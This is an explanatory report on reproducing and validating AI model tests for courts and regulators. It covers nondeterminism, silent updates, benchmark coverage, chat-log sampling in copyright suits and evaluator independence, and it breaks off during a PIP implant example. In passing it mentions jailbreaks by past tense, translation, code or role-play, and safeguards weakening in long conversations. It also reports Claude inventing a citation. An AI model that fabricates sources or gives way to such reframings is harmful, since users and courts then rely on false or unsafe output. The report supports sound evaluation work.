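According to Thinking Machines Lab, a model's answer to the same prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software groups its additions differently for different batch sizes, which can change the answer. Engineers often attribute the variation to processor cores that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab disagrees because a model normally produces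 identical results when the server processes an identical batch.

To measure the effect, the lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. This software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models. A company that runs its own model can use such software, but one that rents a model usually has to accept whatever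 its provider uses.

Hardware also affects whether a result repeats. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a competition math test, had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The differences began where two tokens were nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another.

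The 9-point figure is partly due to the test's small size. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 math problems, the standard deviation of the same model's score was about one point. Rounding would probably change many of the chatbot's 520 responses but have little effect on its failure rate.

Yuan and colleagues recommend either a single run at temperature zero with 32-bit arithmetic or several runs with random sampling, reported with error bars. Software fixes can also reduce the differences between number formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents a fix that slows a model by less than 4% on small batches but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

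### Model updates

Sampling and rounding make a model's test results vary around an average, so repeating the test more times gives a better estimate of that average. An update to the model can change the average, and further runs then improve the estimate only for the updated model.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced updates. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Each time, they asked for one token and the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities normally fluctuate a little, so the researchers flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual range.

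They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models whose weights anyone can download, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a change, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but any of these could affect a rerun.

Other changes are public but easy to miss. A name such as "deepseek-chat" is an alias that the provider can point to a newer model at any time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, counted ten documented releases behind that name in 19 months. All nine developers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a name that stays tied to one version. Even a fixed name may not cover the system prompt, the safety filters or the way the provider routes requests. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't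 help, because it reduces variation only while the model stays the same.

### Tools and websites

Changes to websites can also affect test results for AI agents that browse the web. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes tests on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. About 48 of the original tasks had become impossible, and another 50 involved things like bookings and needed new dates. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), results can also depend on the tester's location, the time of the run and temporary changes on a site's servers. For *RMSWeb* (2026), researchers ran all their models in the same period, which makes the comparison fairer, but nobody can repeat it a year later on the same versions of the websites.

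If the symptom chatbot looked up which clinics were open, the company would have to save the pages the chatbot retrieved so that testers could replay them in a rerun. The rerun would not test how the chatbot handles a clinic's new website.

### The scoring model

A scoring model can give the same response different marks on different occasions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes this problem from bias, in which a scorer may make the same mistake every time.

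Estimates of how consistently scorers repeat their judgments vary widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent scorer on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 14 scorers choosing the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, each scorer's individual verdicts matched its own majority verdict at least about 96% of the time. But repeatability is only weak evidence that a scorer's verdicts are correct, because even the most repeatable of the 14 changed its verdict on 19% of the items when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

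Sometimes most of the variation comes from sources other than the scorer. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times with identical settings. About 60% of the variance in the agent's overall score came from whether it passed a formal check of task completion, and in 16 of the 32 scenarios it passed in some runs but not others. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had one model score the same material ten times. The average scores were stable enough to separate good systems from bad ones, but not to separate systems with neighboring ranks.

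The company can measure the two sources of variation separately. If it scores its 520 saved responses again, any change in the marks comes from the scorer. It can then collect new responses to see how much the chatbot varies.

### How much whole results vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' scores vary between repeated runs. They tested three models with two sets of tools at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 programming tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero didn't make the scores steadier. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and led to different solutions. One combination solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

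Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Scores typically varied more between identical runs than average scores differed between pairings. When the researchers compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Rerunning a finished program hardly changed its score, so the variation came mainly from the agents' work. A team that reruns only the scoring would therefore greatly underestimate the variation.

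### Humanity's First Exam

A high average score isn't enough for some uses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated the chance that a model would get 16 answers right in a row, four to each question in a group. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *n*. The group's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A single mistake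 in six tries at one question cuts the group's score to a third. The five models averaged 86% on this measure.

Most of that drop came from also requiring right answers to the three variants. When the researchers required four right answers to the same question, the five models still averaged about 96%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The company would therefore learn more by sending its chest-pain message in several wordings than by repeating only the original.

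The percentages don't apply to the symptom chatbot, because the researchers chose questions that had already made at least one model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about images. Kelly and colleagues also call their scoring model "deterministic" because they ran it at temperature zero. That claim is too strong, given what Thinking Machines Lab found. They did have a second model review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly right.

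### Two judges who asked twice

In October 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot gave a New York court three different answers to the same question. The case, *In re Weber*, was a dispute over a family trust in which an expert had used Copilot to check a calculation of investment losses, but couldn't recall the prompt or explain how Copilot works. The judge asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. Copilot answered $949,070.97 on one court computer, $948,209.63 on another and a little more than $951,000 on a third.

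The judge acknowledged that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that there should be a hearing on whether experts generally accept the method. The judge had already rejected the expert's calculations for other reasons, so Copilot didn't decide the case. Goldman argues in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* that no special rule was needed. An expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to disclose it so that the other side can check the numbers, and the same duty covers questions put to a chatbot.

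A month earlier, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom had taken a much more relaxed view in a concurrence, a separate opinion that doesn't bind other courts. *United States v. Deleon* (2024) concerned whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked chatbots what the phrase ordinarily means and was unsettled when Claude answered the same question twice in slightly different words. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, using a new chat every time. The 30 answers varied in length and examples but shared what he called a "common core" of restraint by physical force or a device. Newsom concluded that the variation was normal because ordinary people would also phrase their answers differently.

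If *Weber* means that any variation counts against a method, its standard is too strict. Courts have admitted results from validated DNA software despite the same kind of variation. The three Copilot figures were within about 0.3% of each other. The bigger problem, which three identical figures would not have solved, was that nobody had shown any of them to be correct.

Newsom's method works for finding out what a model typically says, but not for finding rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice one time in 200, ten answers in a row will all be safe about 95% of the time. In medical advice, even a small difference in wording, such as "today" versus "tomorrow", can be a failure. Newsom read the answers and then decided that they agreed, but a tester should define agreement in advance. Anybody can check Newsom's judgment, though, because the question, the date and all the responses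 were published, whereas the expert in *Weber* couldn't supply the prompt.

### Reproducing a rate

Other people can reproduce a failure rate even if no two runs match. Suppose the company says its chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 200 urgent messages. A test of 520 such messages should then produce between zero and five dangerous responses about 95% of the time. Three dangerous responses would be consistent with the claim, while 15 would be strong evidence that the claim was wrong or that something had changed.

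The plaintiff's expert found 26 dangerous responses where the company had found none. If the failures were spread over many messages, chance can explain the difference, and the expert's result still supports the company's claim that the chatbot fails on fewer than one in 100 such messages. But if all 26 came from three messages that drew a dangerous response nearly every time, the company had only about a 0.2% chance of finding none. The judge should then ask whether the two sides tested the same version, used the same settings and scored the responses the same way.

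### What to keep for a rerun

To let somebody else repeat a test, a company needs to keep

- the exact messages, the system prompt and any earlier conversation, including whether each message started a new chat;
- the model's fixed version name, the provider and the time of each request;
- the temperature, the length limit, the reasoning setting and any other options, including those left at their defaults;
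- for a model it runs itself, the weights, number format, hardware and software versions;
- the tools available to the model and a copy of everything they returned;
- every response in full, including refusals, errors and repeated attempts;
- the scoring model's version, settings and instructions, and every mark it gave.

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. Kelly and colleagues found that raising this setting from low to high increased one Google model's score on the 16-answer measure from 63.1% to 80.5%. A tester who leaves the setting at its default may not know which level that is, and the provider can change the default.

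### When the model is no longer available

A regulator reviewing a new product can ask for tests of the version the company wants to sell, but a lawsuit concerns the version the plaintiff used, which may have been withdrawn long before trial.

A retired model is sometimes still available from another host. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's AWS Bedrock listed it until September 10. That would have given an expert another 143 days to repeat a test, though a different host may use different filters or number formats. Replicate, another hosting company, keeps old versions available and labels each with a code calculated from its contents, so an expert who recorded the code can confirm that the version is the same.

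A provider can also redirect requests for a retired model to its replacement. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results. An expert who missed such a switch could test the wrong model.

If no copy of the old version exists, nobody can collect new responses from it, but physicians can still rescore the saved ones, so the company should keep them in full. Tests of the successor are only indirect evidence about the old version. An expert could compare the successor's responses with the saved ones, but two versions that respond similarly to 520 messages may still differ in how often they fail.

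A company that rents its model can prepare for the model's retirement. Once the supplier announces the date, the company can send every test message many more times and save the responses. If it expects a lawsuit, it can also ask the supplier to keep a copy of the model, since the plaintiff may want to test it too.

### Rerunning the 520 conversations

The invented company's file contains far more than the expert in *Weber* could supply, but it doesn't show whether the version number is a fixed name or an alias. It also lacks the scoring model's version and instructions, so another team could send the same messages but might score the responses differently. Because staff sent each message only once, the file has no evidence of whether repeating the test would give the same result.

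The company could first score the saved responses ten more times. It could then send each message to the chatbot ten times, over several days and at different times of day so that the server load varies. It could also give the file to a team that had no part in the original test and ask it to do the same. If that team has to ask the company for a missing setting, the file is incomplete.

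## Whether the test inputs cover real use

Coverage is how well the test inputs represent the conditions in which people will use the model. Users will write messages that differ from the company's 520 test conversations, no matter how many times the company repeats them. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one mix of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another mix, unless the tester has a reason to link the two. The failures could all come from a kind of input that is rare in the test but common in real use.

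### Short tests and long conversations

Suppose 10% of urgent conversations have more than 20 messages. The chatbot never gives dangerous advice in the shorter conversations, but it does in one of every 20 longer ones, so it fails in one of every 200 urgent conversations. The company tested only one-message conversations, so its test would find no failures, even with 520,000 messages. If staff had instead drawn 520 urgent conversations at random from real use, about 52 would have been long, and the test would have had a 93% chance of catching at least one failure.

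The company can still calculate an overall upper limit on the failure rate if it knows how common long conversations are. Its clean result limits the rate in short conversations to 0.57%, assuming that one-message tests represent them. The test doesn't rule out failure in every long conversation. Weighting the two by their shares gives an overall limit of 10.5%, nearly all of it from the untested long conversations. To lower that limit, the company has to test long conversations or argue that length makes no difference. That argument would be hard to make because OpenAI has said publicly that its own safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

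A test's inputs can differ from what users send in ways other than length. A test can also fail to cover real use because the score doesn't measure the property the company claims, or because the model does well only on familiar wordings.

### Prompts unlike the ones users send

Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur used two measures of similarity, one based on shared words, with more weight on rare ones, and the other on a small neural network's representation of each sentence's meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Between benchmark prompts and real queries, the averages were 0.057 and 0.055, less than a third as high.

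Some of that gap is unavoidable because harmful requests cover fewer subjects than everyday chat. Kaur also found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so good results on both are not much better evidence about ordinary use than a good result on one.

The comparison doesn't measure how well the benchmarks match deliberate attacks. Their designers meant to imitate attackers, and the prompts may closely resemble real attacks even though they look nothing like ordinary traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. Ordinary traffic matters more for the symptom chatbot, since someone with chest pain isn't trying to trick it. The company could compare its 520 messages with what callers tell a nurse telephone line. But a similarity score would be only a rough check, because two messages can describe the same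 heart attack in almost entirely different words.

### Scores that measure something else

A test has construct validity if its score measures the property it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 papers on language model benchmarks from leading conferences, documents weaknesses in the benchmarks' construct validity, and provides a checklist for designers. It warns that a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the intended property can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and bad policy.

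*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two ideas from measurement theory to examine 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same property should agree with one another (convergent validity), and tests of different properties shouldn't agree too closely (discriminant validity). The invented company could test convergent validity by comparing its scoring model's marks with physicians' marks. It could test discriminant validity by checking whether the model's marks depend on how long or polite a response is. If the model passes nearly every polite response regardless of the advice given, it is measuring politeness.

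Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose a user mentions a tight chest but not the pain in their arm. A good nurse would ask about arm pain. A chatbot that doesn't ask might give sensible advice for heartburn, and no sentence in the response would look wrong. Williams describes the same problem in legal drafting, where nothing in a document shows which case was left out, so a reviewer can find the omission only by redoing the research. To catch a chatbot's omissions, physicians would have to write down in advance what it should ask about each set of symptoms.

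### Familiar and new wordings

A model can learn to refuse a particular wording without learning to avoid the harm. Kaur notes that published attacks have succeeded by putting a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play.

Users of the symptom chatbot will describe the same symptom in different words. One might write "chest pain" and another "it's like somebody is sitting on me". If staff adjusted the system prompt until the words "chest pain" always led to emergency advice, testing 520 messages containing those words would give very little evidence of how the chatbot handles the second user's message. The company should therefore withhold whole groups of similar wordings from the staff who adjust the prompt, and report the results for those groups separately. If the chatbot fails on none of 500 familiar wordings and 15 of 500 new ones, the 3% failure rate is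 the better guide to how it will perform after release.

### A legal assistant, link by link

Even when each test is sound, the tests together may not support the claim a company wants to make. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes checking whether five things stay the same wherever an argument moves from one study to the next: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of them changes, somebody has to supply evidence that the inference still holds despite the difference.

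Reynolds's main example is an employment-law group in Ontario that wants a tool to search its legal database and draft one-page memos, which a lawyer then reviews line by line. The tool would handle two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should get. The developer of the underlying model reports a high score for legal reasoning. The argument for using the tool has seven links, and Reynolds uses made-up results for the firm's own test.

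| Link | What changes | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions to new questions of the same kind | Cases | Whatever the developer can supply | Conditional |
| Benchmark score to the tool's drafts for the firm | System, cases, conditions, outcome | One tool can't show whether scores predict errors | Unresolved |
| Drafts to reviewed memos, on termination clauses | Outcome | 38 of 200 drafts defective, 1 of 200 after review | Supported |
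| Normal searches to searches with irrelevant cases added | Conditions | 2 of 200 defective after review | Unresolved |
| Termination clauses to notice periods | Cases | 18 of 200 defective after review | Defeated |
| Current version to a later one | System, period | None | Unresolved |
| Error rates to a decision to use the tool | From measurement to policy | Costs, duties and values also matter | Not settled by testing |

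The firm set its pass mark before the test. To pass, the firm had to be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos were defective, and no memo could contain a citation that couldn't be traced to a source. One defective memo in 200 puts the upper bound on the defect rate at 2.35%, which is within the limit, but two put it at 3.11%, which is over. The defect rate was 0.5% for termination clauses and 9% for notice periods, so pooling the 400 ordinary requests would give a rate of 4.75% that is accurate for neither.

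The firm's test replaced the benchmark score rather than confirming it, because the firm can rely on its own 200 termination-clause memos without deciding whether the model is good at "legal reasoning". Reynolds thinks this is often the better approach.

Multiplying percentages from separate studies can miss failures that none of the studies measured. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the materials, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a tool's drafts. If the tool also overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will lack a controlling case even though both percentages are accurate. In a similar real example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up their answers in a trusted database, but researchers then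 found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to two of them.

Matching studies can also mislead. Reviewers might catch 90% of errors on average but miss most errors from the highest-scoring systems, because these systems tend to leave out authorities rather than invent citations. Applying the average to the best system would then overstate how much review helps.

The 520 conversations are evidence only of how the symptom chatbot responds to messages from staff. To draw conclusions about users' health, we would have to infer how it responds to users' messages, then what users do, and finally how their health is affected. A clinical study with real patients would leave much less to infer.

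### A test plan for the symptom chatbot

The company should describe real use before arguing that a test covers it. Its chatbot is intended for adults who describe their own symptoms in English, but parents will also ask about their children, and some people will write in other languages. Both would probably count as foreseeable misuse under the EU AI Act, and a US court judging the design would consider whether they were foreseeable.

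The company then divides these uses into groups, which statisticians call strata, and decides how many conversations to run in each. The groups mustn't overlap, so it needs a rule for conversations that fit more than one, such as putting a long conversation about a child in the group for long conversations. Within each group, it should draw real messages at random rather than ask staff to invent them. A conversation counts as one trial however many messages it contains.

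The shares and results below are invented.

| Urgent conversations | Share of use | Trials | Dangerous advice | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with clear symptoms | 65% | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Short, with vague symptoms or a key one missing | 15% | 500 | 2 | 0.06% |
| More than 20 messages | 10% | 500 | 25 | 0.50% |
| About a child | 7% | 500 | 5 | 0.07% |
| Not in English | 3% | 500 | 10 | 0.06% |

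The chatbot gave dangerous advice in 42 of the 2,500 trials, or one in 60. The test overrepresented rare kinds of conversation, so the company has to weight each group's failure rate by its share of use. This gives an expected failure rate of 0.69%, or one in 145. Long conversations make up a tenth of use but nearly three-quarters of the expected failures, so the company should fix those failures first.

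Each group gets 500 trials regardless of its share of use. If the company allocated trials in proportion to use, the non-English group would get only 75, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 even if none failed. With 500 trials and no failures in every group, the company could rule out that rate in all five groups at once with 95% confidence. The FDA asks for results by subgroup for similar reasons.

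The weights are estimates of each conversation type's share of use. If long conversations make up 20% of use rather than 10%, and the share of short, clear ones falls by the same amount, the overall rate rises to about 1.2%. Before release, the company could estimate the shares from a nurse line's records or a small trial, and it should correct them once it has real users.

Finally, the company should say what it left out. This plan omits photographs, attempts to trick the chatbot and conversations that users resume the next day. If such uses make up 2% of urgent conversations, the company can't claim an overall failure rate below 2% without further argument. Alternatively, it could block those uses or exclude them from its claim. It also needs a separate set of non-urgent conversations to count unnecessary referrals.

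The example test record covers the first row at best.

### Five million records from Claude

Once a product is on sale, records of real conversations can show what users write and how the model responds. The most detailed court disputes over such records come from copyright cases. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers allege that Anthropic's Claude models reproduce their song lyrics, and they asked for records of users' prompts and the models' responses.

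In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" from before and after the lawsuit began (*Judge Van Keulen discovery order Mar 25 2025*). She also barred Anthropic from later denying that the sample represented the larger six-month dataset. She left the sample size to the parties, who couldn't agree.

Both sides accepted a 95% confidence level and assumed that 0.006% of records, or 60 in a million, were relevant. The standard formula for the sample size is then

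*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *E*²)

where *p* is the expected share of relevant records and *E* is the margin of error relative to that share. With a margin of 25%, an estimate of 60 per million would mean a range from 45 to 75. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), Anthropic proposed that margin, which requires about a million records. The publishers wanted a margin of 5% and 24.5 million records.

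The publishers argued that a small sample would miss rare but important events, such as an Anthropic founder using Claude to search for the publishers' lyrics. They added that different kinds of request occur at different rates, so a single assumed rate wouldn't fit them all. Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused it of infringement on a massive scale but were now treating requests for lyrics as extremely rare. It said the extra precision from a larger sample wouldn't justify the extra work. It also wanted to draw the sample at random from the whole period, because choosing particular dates could over-represent weekends or days when the publishers' investigators were using Claude.

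The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) set the sample at five million prompts with their responses, for a margin of about 11.3%. Experts for both sides had testified that margins from 10% to 25% would be valid. The judge gave Anthropic's expert less credence because the expert's declaration cited an article with a title and authors that Claude had made up when Anthropic's lawyers used it to format citations.

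Half the records had to come from the 27 days before the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after it, drawn at random within each period. This makes the two periods easy to compare. But anyone calculating a single rate for the whole six months has to weight each half by the total number of records in its period, just as the symptom company has to weight its five groups.

The same order dealt with the publishers' own tests. The publishers had handed over the nearly 5,000 prompts and responses they relied on, and Anthropic asked for the rest, arguing that each success might have taken hundreds of failed attempts. The judge refused for the time being, because prompts written for a legal investigation can reveal lawyers' thinking. So a company may not automatically get every run the other side made.

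The dispute over records has since grown. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered Anthropic in July to keep 500 million randomly selected records and any others from the same period that contain certain terms.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI in New York, partly over ChatGPT responses that they say copy their articles. In a brief, OpenAI (2025) says the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million and later accepted 20 million. The publishers chose the conversations from a list that showed details such as dates but not content.

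The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI offered to search it for passages and terms connected with the publishers' work. It cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. It also argued that removing names doesn't protect somebody who has discussed their finances or immigration status. The publishers wanted the whole sample and said OpenAI had already agreed to provide it, which OpenAI denied.

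Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Wang found that conversations that copied articles were relevant to the publishers' claims and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defense. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein relied on three protections for users: the limit of 20 million chat logs, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who may see the data.

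Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang's March order added 88 million records from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. The earlier records matter because a low rate of copying with the filter is weak evidence about how often ChatGPT copied articles without it.

OpenAI has since used the 20 million conversations in its defense. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes an October brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the sample, or about one in 830,000 conversations. If the sample were random, the 95% interval would run from about one in 1.3 million to one in 560,000. Sampling error therefore matters less than which conversations were in the sample and what the expert counted as copying.

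The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and business accounts. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI also replaced millions of the conversations they had chosen and removed so much text from the rest that the logs became "unusable". They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, but the court does not appear to have ruled on this. Rijo (2026) reported on November 2, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the publishers were also still waiting for a decision on whether they can win without a trial.

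### Using logs to test the symptom chatbot

The plaintiff in the heart-attack lawsuit could cite these rulings to ask for a large random sample of the chatbot's conversations, divided by software version. The rulings covered only what a company must hand over, not whether five million or 20 million conversations are enough to prove anything or whether a jury may hear about them.

The same statistics apply here. If one in 100 conversations describes an emergency and one in 200 of those ends in dangerous advice, this failure occurs in one conversation in 20,000, close to the rate the parties assumed in *Concord*. Estimating that rate to within 25% would take about 1.2 million conversations, of which about 12,300 would be urgent. A physician reading one urgent conversation a minute would need around 205 hours to review them.

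Bad medical advice is harder to find than copies of copyrighted songs or articles, because a computer has no original text to compare it with. A search for "chest pain" would reduce the number of conversations to read but miss everyone who described it in other words, so physicians should also read a random sample of the conversations the search didn't return. Privacy is also a bigger obstacle than in a copyright case, because nearly every conversation is about somebody's health.

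Even a complete set of logs wouldn't show what happened to the users afterward. A person who follows the advice to stay at home and then has a heart attack probably won't come back to report it. In the log, that conversation looks the same as one with somebody who felt better after an hour. The company could send a follow-up message the next day, but the people who were harmed may be the least likely to answer. If 600 of 1,000 users reply and three report serious harm, the rate among those who replied is 0.5%. If ten of the 400 who didn't reply were also seriously harmed, the rate among all 1,000 is 1.3%. With the users' permission, hospital records could supply some of the missing outcomes.

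Users who leave, or who stop asking about a topic, also distort later logs. People who get a useless answer about a child's fever may never ask the chatbot about a child again. A sample taken a year after release would contain fewer conversations about children, and the chatbot's average score could improve even if its advice about them hadn't. The company should therefore keep a sample from the first weeks after release and compare what people asked then with what they ask later.

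## Whether the evaluator is independent

The invented company's staff wrote the 520 messages, ran the conversations, chose the scoring model and decided when to stop. Any of those choices could have made a clean result more likely, even if nobody intended it. An outside evaluator might have chosen differently, but people call very different arrangements "independent". A judge or reviewer can break independence into six parts and check each one:

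- who pays the evaluator;
- who picks the evaluator;
- who decides what to test and what counts as a failure;
- how much access the evaluator gets to the model and the developer's records;
- who can edit, delay or stop publication;
- whether the evaluator or its staff own shares in the developer or have other ties to it.

### Passing one check and failing another

Suppose the company hires a testing firm that owns none of its shares. If the firm sends the same 520 messages and scores the responses with the company's scoring model, it will probably report much the same result, because the company still decided what to test and what to count.

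The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health controlled their own test, but as outsiders they couldn't read the product's system prompt or examine a version before release.

METR, a US nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It took no payment, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition in the report.

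Control over publication matters even if every evaluator is honest. If the chatbot's failure rate is one in 200, a single test of 520 conversations will find no failures only about 7% of the time. But if the company commissions five such tests from five honest firms and can withhold any report of failures, it has a 32% chance of getting at least one clean report to show a regulator. With ten tests, the chance is 54%. The company could remove doubt about withheld reports by registering every test before it starts.

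### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements change findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants must hire auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, all of which used private audit firms.

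The existing system had safeguards. An audit firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

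- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

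Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Their readings were also higher, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap between reported and actual pollution.

Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that emissions from plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from the other plants. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

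Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, firms still reported differently under the new system, where somebody other than the plant had hired them and might check their work. So the difference didn't arise just because the new system attracted more honest firms.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeat measurements do little good if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired next year. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

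A regulator could copy most of this for chatbots. It could assign evaluators from a list, pay them from a fund, and have a second team resend a fifth of the messages, or 104 out of 520. If an evaluator reported no failures for a chatbot that fails once in 20 conversations, the second team would find at least one failure more than 99% of the time. If the chatbot fails once in 200, the team would find one only about 41% of the time, and a single failure wouldn't show that the first evaluator had been dishonest. The regulator would also need legal power over developers, because a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can turn away one it didn't choose. Gujarat has such power over plants and can close one that submits no audit.

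### Bias without fraud

Who an evaluator works for can affect the result even if the evaluator is honest. In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk on two scales. The researchers told some of them they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defense. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap was larger on the scale that left more to the scorer's judgment.

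Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that the companies paid seemed to have more business at stake.

For the symptom chatbot, this is a reason to decide how to score borderline answers, such as "see a doctor tomorrow", before the test. Instructions that cover these answers leave less to the scorer's judgment, so it matters less who hired the scorer.

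### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its files. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. PIP had chosen and paid a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality system and design file.

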